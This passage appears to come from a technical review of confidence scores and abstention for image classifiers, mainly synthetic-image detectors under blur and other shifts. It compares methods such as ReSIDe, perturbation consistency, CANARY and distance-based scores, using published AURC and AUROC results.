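With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the last term is about 0.03. If the distributions don't overlap, the first term is α, the same as the loss from abstaining on every input.

Kalai and Kanade also show why a bounded density ratio can make abstention unnecessary. If the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the new ones are uniform between 0 and ½, the distance between the distributions is ½, but the density ratio never exceeds 2. Answering every input can therefore at most double the error rate, which may be better than abstaining.

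Neither result gives a guarantee for a fixed threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP), because both algorithms use the new unlabelled inputs to decide where to abstain, and a fixed threshold is set without them. Saeed and colleagues also state that their certificates can't cover unseen shifts.

### Why average confidence cannot show the direction

In the earlier invented example of a detector that labels nearly every image "real", swapping the two classes' logit gaps reversed the ranking but left the distribution of confidences unchanged. Any rule based only on the confidences and predicted labels would give the same result in both versions, so it would be wrong in one of them.

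Some methods estimate accuracy from average confidence, which assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues prove that, for this to hold, the inputs at each confidence level must have the same average true class probabilities before and after the shift. A shift doesn't always break this condition, but checking it requires those true probabilities. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an extra output layer trained on the original data. On blurred images, that layer might make the same mistakes as the detector.

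Unlabelled outputs can still help detect a shift. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each label was predicted in windows of 50 inputs with its usual frequency. This test detected 95% to 99% of the shifts in class frequency that monitors based on confidence or the model's internal features missed. It might also detect when a detector starts labelling nearly everything "real", but it wouldn't show whether the confidence ranking had inverted.

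### A small labelled audit

An operator who can label a few recent inputs can test the direction. After sorting the predictions by confidence and splitting them at the median, the operator labels a random sample of n from each half and compares the error rates. If the more confident half has the higher error rate, the ranking is probably inverted. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

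√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

| Errors in the more confident half | Errors in the less confident half | Labels in each half | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 50 | 5.8 |
| 55% | 45% | 50 | 1.0 |
| 55% | 45% | 200 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 1% | 200 | 1.4 |

A hundred labels are therefore enough to reveal a strong inversion. The invented detector whose logit gaps average 4 for correct answers and 5 for errors would have error rates of 69% and 31% in the two halves, a difference of about four standard errors with 50 labels in each. Weak inversions require more labels. If the true difference is 10 percentage points, the measured difference would reach two standard errors in only about 50% of audits with 200 labels in each half. Raising that to 80% would take about 400 labels in each half.

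Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If the halves had equal error rates, a weekly audit would show a difference of two standard errors in the wrong direction about once a year.

The sample must include rejected inputs so that the operator can check whether the rejected answers were better than the accepted ones. Sharp and blurred images need separate audits, since pooling them can hide an inversion in one group. Comparing the more and less confident halves also misses errors at the extremes. In the earlier example with errors at ranks 1, 2, 9 and 10, both halves have an error rate of 40%, although the two most confident answers are wrong. An operator who accepts only a small share of inputs should therefore also label some of the most confident answers.

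Labelling may be difficult. Zheng and Seidman describe modern synthetic images as almost visually indistinguishable from real ones, so a reviewer's guess may not be a reliable label. One solution is to send images of known origin through the same cameras, compression and resizing as the ordinary inputs.

For predictable changes, the operator can run this audit before deployment. Blurring a labelled image doesn't change its label, so the operator can blur the calibration set and test on it without new labelling. Zheng and Seidman consider such test sets feasible for common shifts, but point out that nobody can anticipate exactly which changes a detector will meet, such as images from generators that don't exist yet.

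## Can the score be reversed, supplemented or replaced?

If errors tend to get more confidence than correct answers, an operator can reverse the score and keep the least confident answers. This would correct the ranking under that shift but make it wrong on ordinary images. Other methods supplement or replace maximum softmax probability (MSP) with information from the network's hidden layers or from altered copies of the image. Two of them, ReSIDe and perturbation consistency, have results on images where MSP was inverted. The others were tested only where MSP still ranked predictions better than chance.

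### Reversing the score

Reversing a score flips the order of each error relative to each correct answer, so a failure AUROC of 0.30 becomes 0.70. The ResNet50's failure AUROC on blurred images was at most 0.30, so reversing its MSP would have given at least 0.70.

The effect of reversing the score on AURC depends on how the errors were ranked. If the error rate is 50% and the errors were spread down from the top of the order exactly as the correct answers were spread up from the bottom, the reversed AURC is one minus the original. AURC would then fall from 0.73 to about 0.27 for the ResNet50 and from 0.65 to about 0.35 for the Swin-T. Other rankings that fit the ResNet50's published AURC would give reversed values from 0.17 to 0.50. Zheng and Seidman did not test a reversed score, so only these calculations are available.

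On compressed images, where MSP worked well, the same reversal would raise the ResNet50's AURC from 0.19 to between 0.61 and 0.82. The ResNet50 misclassified only 2.4% of familiar images. If all those errors were in the less confident half, the error rate at 50% coverage would be zero with MSP and 4.8% with the reversed score.

Whether to reverse the score therefore has to depend on the images. Software can estimate how blurred an image is without knowing whether it is real or synthetic, so a system could reverse the score only for blurred images. But someone must first use labelled images to establish that blur inverts this detector's ranking, and how strong the blur has to be. The system must also avoid confusing blur with other changes, such as low resolution, for which MSP was still somewhat useful.

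A reversed score also needs its own threshold. With two classes, one minus MSP never exceeds 0.5, so a system that kept its old threshold of 0.9 would reject every blurred image.

An operator who knows that blur has reversed the detector's raw score could change its answers as well as its confidences. The invented detector calls every image "real", with logit gaps averaging 4 for real images and 5 for synthetic ones. Reversing its confidence and keeping only the third of images with the smallest gaps gives an error rate of 24% on those images. Answering "synthetic" whenever the gap exceeds 4.5 instead raises accuracy on all images from 50% to 69%. Both repairs require the same knowledge of how blur moved the scores.

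### How ReSIDe combines hidden layers

Zheng and Seidman's fix, ReSIDe, leaves the detector and its answers unchanged. It computes a confidence score at each of many hidden layers, then learns how to combine them.

The first step collects features from the training images after each of the ResNet50's 16 residual blocks or the Swin-T's 12 transformer blocks. Averaging these features over image positions gives one list of numbers per image and block.

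Spherical k-means, a clustering algorithm, then groups each layer's lists by direction, ignoring their magnitude and the labels "real" and "synthetic". The number of groups, set by a measure of how well separated they are, ranged from two to five in the ResNet50 and from two to three in the Swin-T. Each group has a centroid, which represents its typical direction.

For a new image, ReSIDe measures the cosine similarity between the image's features and each centroid, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zheng and Seidman treat these similarities as the layer's logits, because an ordinary logit also measures how well the features match a template for a class. MSP, or any other score based on logits, then turns them into a confidence for that layer. An image that clearly resembles one centroid gets a high confidence, and an image between two centroids gets a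 low one. Since the clusters need not correspond to "real" and "synthetic", an answer with high confidence can still be wrong.

The final score is a weighted sum of the confidences from all the layers, including the original output:

g = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The ResNet50 needs 17 weights and the Swin-T needs 13. ReSIDe learns them from labelled validation images by comparing each correct prediction with each wrong one. The loss for a pair is

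ln(1 + exp(g(wrong) − g(correct)))

The loss is 0.13 if the correct prediction scores 2 higher than the wrong one, 0.69 if they are tied and 2.13 if the correct prediction scores 2 lower. Lowering the average loss therefore tends to move correct predictions above wrong ones.

The loss also limits the AURC. Every pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least ln 2, so dividing the average loss by ln 2 gives a number no smaller than the share of such pairs. Zheng and Seidman combine this with an earlier result of Franc and colleagues to show that, at an error rate of r,

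AURC < 2r(1 − r) × (average loss) / ln 2 + 2r²

If no two errors have the same score, the last term falls to about r². At an error rate of 50%, the limit is then 0.72 times the loss plus 0.25. Even a loss of zero would only guarantee an AURC below 0.25, while ranking every correct answer above every error would give 0.15. Minimising the loss lowers the limit but doesn't necessarily lower the AURC, so ReSIDe also measures the AURC on the validation images during training and keeps the weights that gave the lowest value.

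Training starts with all the weight on the layer with the lowest validation AURC. If no combination does better, ReSIDe returns that layer alone, which may be the original output. Learning the weights took minutes on one GPU, and the extra calculations made the detectors about 5% slower.

### What ReSIDe achieved

The following results use MSP as the score at every layer. Zheng and Seidman fitted one set of weights for each kind of shift and another for the mixture.

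| Test images | ResNet50 AURC, MSP → ReSIDe | Swin-T AURC, MSP → ReSIDe |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.7276 → 0.2406 | 0.6535 → 0.2889 |
| JPEG | 0.1922 → 0.1922 | 0.1857 → 0.1764 |
| FGSM | 0.4795 → 0.3449 | 0.3023 → 0.2889 |
| Low resolution | 0.3817 → 0.3610 | 0.4167 → 0.3255 |
| Unseen generators | 0.3684 → 0.3630 | 0.3480 → 0.3193 |
| Unseen subjects | 0.0147 → 0.0095 | 0.0047 → 0.0025 |
| Even mixture | 0.3563 → 0.2004 | 0.3347 → 0.1947 |

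ReSIDe clearly repaired the inversion under blur. At an error rate of 49.5%, an AURC below about 0.365 requires correct answers to outrank errors in most pairs, and both detectors scored well below that. For compressed images, the fitting procedure for the ResNet50 found nothing better than the original MSP, so the result did not change.

The largest reduction in AURC that Zheng and Seidman report is 69.55%, for the ResNet50 under blur with max logit as the underlying score. That percentage is high partly because the starting AURC was worse than that of a random order, against which the reduction is 55%. On low-resolution images and unseen generators, the ResNet50's AURC fell by only about 5% and 1%.

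ReSIDe's results also depended on which score it used. At the Swin-T's final layer, MSP and its four equivalents rank images identically, but under blur ReSIDe's AURC ranged from 0.2187 with the logit margin to 0.3154 with the negative Gini index. ReSIDe combines scores in a weighted sum, which depends on their sizes as well as their order, so scores that rank images identically on their own can produce different rankings when added to others. An operator would have to choose a score using validation images, without knowing which would do best later.

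Zheng and Seidman repeated the fitting three times, and the AURCs hardly varied. This shows that the weights are stable for a given detector, but not how much the results would vary between detectors trained from different random starting points.

### Did ReSIDe learn more than the sign?

ReSIDe's weights can be negative, so it could reverse MSP by giving the original output a negative weight and every hidden layer a weight of zero. The labelled validation images would show that this helps under blur.

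If the ResNet50's correct and wrong predictions mirrored each other, reversing the score alone would have lowered its AURC from 0.73 to 0.27, which is more than nine-tenths of ReSIDe's improvement. With other arrangements of the errors, reversal could account for anywhere from about half to all of the improvement. For the Swin-T, the same mirroring assumption gives an estimated AURC of 0.35. ReSIDe achieved a lower AURC with every score, which suggests that the Swin-T's hidden layers contributed something, but the true AURC of a reversed score could also be lower than 0.35.

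Zheng and Seidman report neither the learned weights nor a result for a reversed score, so readers can't separate the effect of learning the score's sign from the effect of using hidden layers. Testing a reversed score on the same test images would require no new training.

The results on the mixture are better evidence that hidden layers help. The same weights had to work for both blurred images, where MSP was inverted, and compressed images, where it worked. MSP's risk-coverage curve on the mixture was nearly flat, so reversing the score would have left it nearly flat. But ReSIDe lowered the ResNet50's AURC from 0.3563 to 0.2004.

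Even a single layer did much better than the original output. Zheng and Seidman chose the layer with the lowest validation AURC, which gave an AURC of 0.2554 on the mixture for the ResNet50 and 0.2266 for the Swin-T. In these tests, the chosen layer always had a weight of 1, so a negative weight can't explain the improvement. The ResNet50's AURC was identical for MSP and its four equivalents, as it would be for a layer with two clusters. Only the last three blocks had two clusters, so the useful information was probably still present close to the output.

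That information may have been more about the type of image than about individual errors. Suppose a score ranked all the in-distribution and unseen-subject images above the other five sets, and ordered the images at random within these two groups. With the published error rates, its AURC would be about 0.205 for the ResNet50 and 0.182 for the Swin-T, compared with ReSIDe's 0.2004 and 0.1947. A score that only separated the five difficult sets from the rest could therefore do about as well as ReSIDe. Such a score would still be useful in a mixed stream, because the system could abstain on images where the detector's accuracy is close to chance, but it wouldn't help an operator whose images were all blurred.

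All these results use weights fitted on the kinds of shift that appeared in the test. Each validation set had 1,000 labelled images, different from the test images. The blur and JPEG validation images all had the strongest setting used in the tests (a σ of 5 and a quality of 30). For generated images, validation used GLIDE and VQDM, and the test used four newer generators. On these, AURC barely improved for the ResNet50 and improved by 8% for the Swin-T.

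Zheng and Seidman did not test whether weights fitted without one kind of shift, such as blur, work on that shift. They warn that the validation images must be varied enough to prevent overfitting to one shift. The danger is greatest for weights fitted only on blurred images. If those weights reverse MSP, applying them to compressed images could damage a ranking that was already good.

### Testing whether a prediction survives small changes

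Kalita and Singh studied perturbation consistency, which measures how much a prediction changes when someone slightly alters the image. They made six copies of each image by rotating it by two degrees, brightening it, raising its contrast, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly and compressing it as a JPEG. They then calculated:

- the share of copies for which the predicted class stayed the same
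- one minus the average change in MSP

The consistency score is the average of these two numbers. It requires seven passes through the network, and in the reported tests it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as MSP.

On unaltered images, consistency was worse than MSP in every family of networks. For networks with retrained final layers, its failure AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality showing that a small change can alter the predicted class only if the logit gap is at most √2 times the size of the resulting change in the logits. Among images with similar gaps, the small changes moved the logits of correct and wrong predictions by about the same amount. Consistency therefore mostly measured the gap, but took more computation.

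On corrupted images, consistency had a failure AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin under four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower under blur. The blurred copy was the most useful for noisy images, probably because blurring removed some of the noise. If the prediction then changed, it had probably depended on the noise.

They also trained a model to combine consistency with ordinary confidence, and tested what happened when its training data didn't match the test corruption. The change in failure AUROC under noise was:

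| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Change under noise |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Other corruptions, with no noise | +0.002 |
| Unaltered images only | +0.009 |

Fitting the learned combination on the other families of corruption lowered its failure AUROC on blur by 0.046. ReSIDe lacks this kind of test. The features and classifiers here differ from ReSIDe's, so the result doesn't predict how ReSIDe would perform, but it shows that a learned combination can lose almost all its benefit on an unfamiliar shift.

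Consistency did much better against deliberate attacks, some of which had inverted MSP's ranking. In the two attacks limited to 4/255 where MSP's failure AUROC was 0.10 and 0.23, consistency reached 0.85 and 0.87. It used fixed equal weights and no labelled attacks, so learning the sign can't explain its success.

Its success probably depends on the precise pattern of pixel changes that such attacks use, which a slight blur or rotation disrupts. The wrong predictions are therefore easy to change, even though their confidence is high.

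Consistency may not fix the ranking for a detector that labels nearly every blurred image "real". If its errors have larger logit gaps than its correct answers, and small changes move the logits of both by similar amounts, the wrong labels will be harder to flip than the correct ones. At high confidence, the errors' MSPs will also change less, because MSP flattens as it approaches 1. Consistency would then also rank the errors above the correct answers. Kalita and Singh did not test two-class detectors, so this remains a prediction.

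### Measuring distance from familiar images

Several methods compare an image's features with those of training images, on the assumption that a classifier is more likely to be wrong when the features look unusual.

Gogulapati tested a simple distance score on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It measured how far an image's 512 features were from the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class. Its failure AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. A logistic regression combining MSP and entropy reached 0.924, but adding distance lowered it to 0.881. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% error limit, the combination with distance accepted 80.6% of test images, while entropy alone accepted 84.8%. With 250 calibration images, neither distance alone nor the three-part combination yielded a certifiable threshold at that limit.

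So adding a signal can make a score worse. The logistic regression was fitted on 1,000 images that included only 76 errors, and it was trained to predict the probability of an error rather than to rank predictions. Gogulapati used one network and no shifted images, so the result shows that the added signal hurt the score on familiar images, but not whether it would do so on blurred ones.

Shin and Kim compared many such scores on shifted images. Their method, CANARY, supplements MSP with a distance. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. They argue that these directions mainly separate the classes, which MSP already measures. In the remaining directions, CANARY measures the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the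 image is unusual for that class.

CANARY then converts MSP and the distance into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, with higher values for more confident or more typical images. The final score is

w × ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile)

Shin and Kim chose w on unaltered validation images, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on their five main networks. When w is 0.95, a drop in an image's distance percentile from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers its score only as much as an 11% relative drop in its MSP percentile would. When w is 0.70, the same drop in distance percentile lowers the score as much as a 61% relative drop in MSP percentile.

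Their corruption tests, together with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, made 385 tests across the five networks. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by failure AUROC. Its largest loss in failure AUROC was 0.0002, but its average gains were also small. The table gives failure AUROCs averaged over 77 tests for each of three networks. SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis, combines a softmax score with a measure of how unusual the features are, regardless of the predicted class. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the features normally vary.

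| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| SIRC | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

Replacing MSP with a plain distance would have made the ranking worse on all three networks, and Mahalanobis distance inverted it on ViT-B/16. SIRC was safer but less consistent than CANARY. Measured by excess AURC, it matched or improved on MSP in 289 of the 385 tests, and its largest loss in failure AUROC was 0.039.

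These results don't show that CANARY could correct an inverted MSP ranking, because MSP ranked better than chance even for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. CANARY also gives MSP most of the weight, which helps preserve a good ranking but makes a bad one hard to reverse.

Shin and Kim found that CANARY helped most where MSP ranked unaltered images relatively poorly, so they propose using MSP's performance on unaltered images to predict how much CANARY will help. For detectors like Zheng and Seidman's, which probably ranked familiar images well, this method would predict a small gain and miss the inversion under blur.

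They also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error if the shifted image looks typical of the wrong class. This may happen under blur. If a blurred synthetic image has the features of an ordinary photograph, its distance from real training images will be small, so CANARY won't lower its confidence.

### Comparing an image with past errors

Heng and Soh start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. It implies that the best confidence score is the likelihood ratio

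p(image | correct prediction) / p(image | wrong prediction)

or any score that gives the same order. By Bayes' rule, this is the same order as Chow's, so the difficulty again lies in estimating it.

Heng and Soh split the training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Their first score, Δ-KNN, is the average log distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours among the errors, minus the same average among the correct predictions. An image twice as far from the errors as from the correct predictions scores about ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling both distances leaves the score unchanged, so an unusual image doesn't automatically get low confidence. Their second score, Δ-MDS, compares Mahalanobis distances instead. They also add each score to the logit margin.

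The table gives the normalised AURC on ordinary ImageNet images and on mixtures of ordinary and shifted images, averaged over seven test sets for CLIP and four for EVA.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.188 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.276 | 0.180 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit margin | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Δ-MDS plus logit margin | 0.177 | 0.157 |
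| SIRC | 0.819 | 0.295 |

The best combination more than halved CLIP's normalised AURC and reduced EVA's by 41%, but more than four-fifths of each improvement came from switching from MSP to the logit margin. With two classes, the logit margin and MSP rank images identically, so a detector of synthetic images would gain nothing from the switch. On the shifted Amazon reviews, where the margin did slightly worse than MSP, the best combination lowered the normalised AURC only from 0.401 to 0.387.

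SIRC did worse than MSP for both image classifiers in these tests. Its normalised AURC for CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images was 1.04, slightly worse than random. Shin and Kim got much better results with it on other networks, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the classifier.

MSP also ranked better than chance in Heng and Soh's tests of CLIP and EVA, so they did not test these scores on an inverted ranking either. Applying the scores to a detector under blur would raise two problems. An accurate detector may make very few errors on its training images, which leaves little data for estimating the ratio's denominator. Those errors would also come from sharp images, and their features may be quite different from those of errors on blurred images. Labelled blurred images would solve both problems and allow the ratio to be fitted in the correct direction. But the method would then need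 the same kind of data as ReSIDe, and its results on blur would not show how well it handles a shift without labelled examples.
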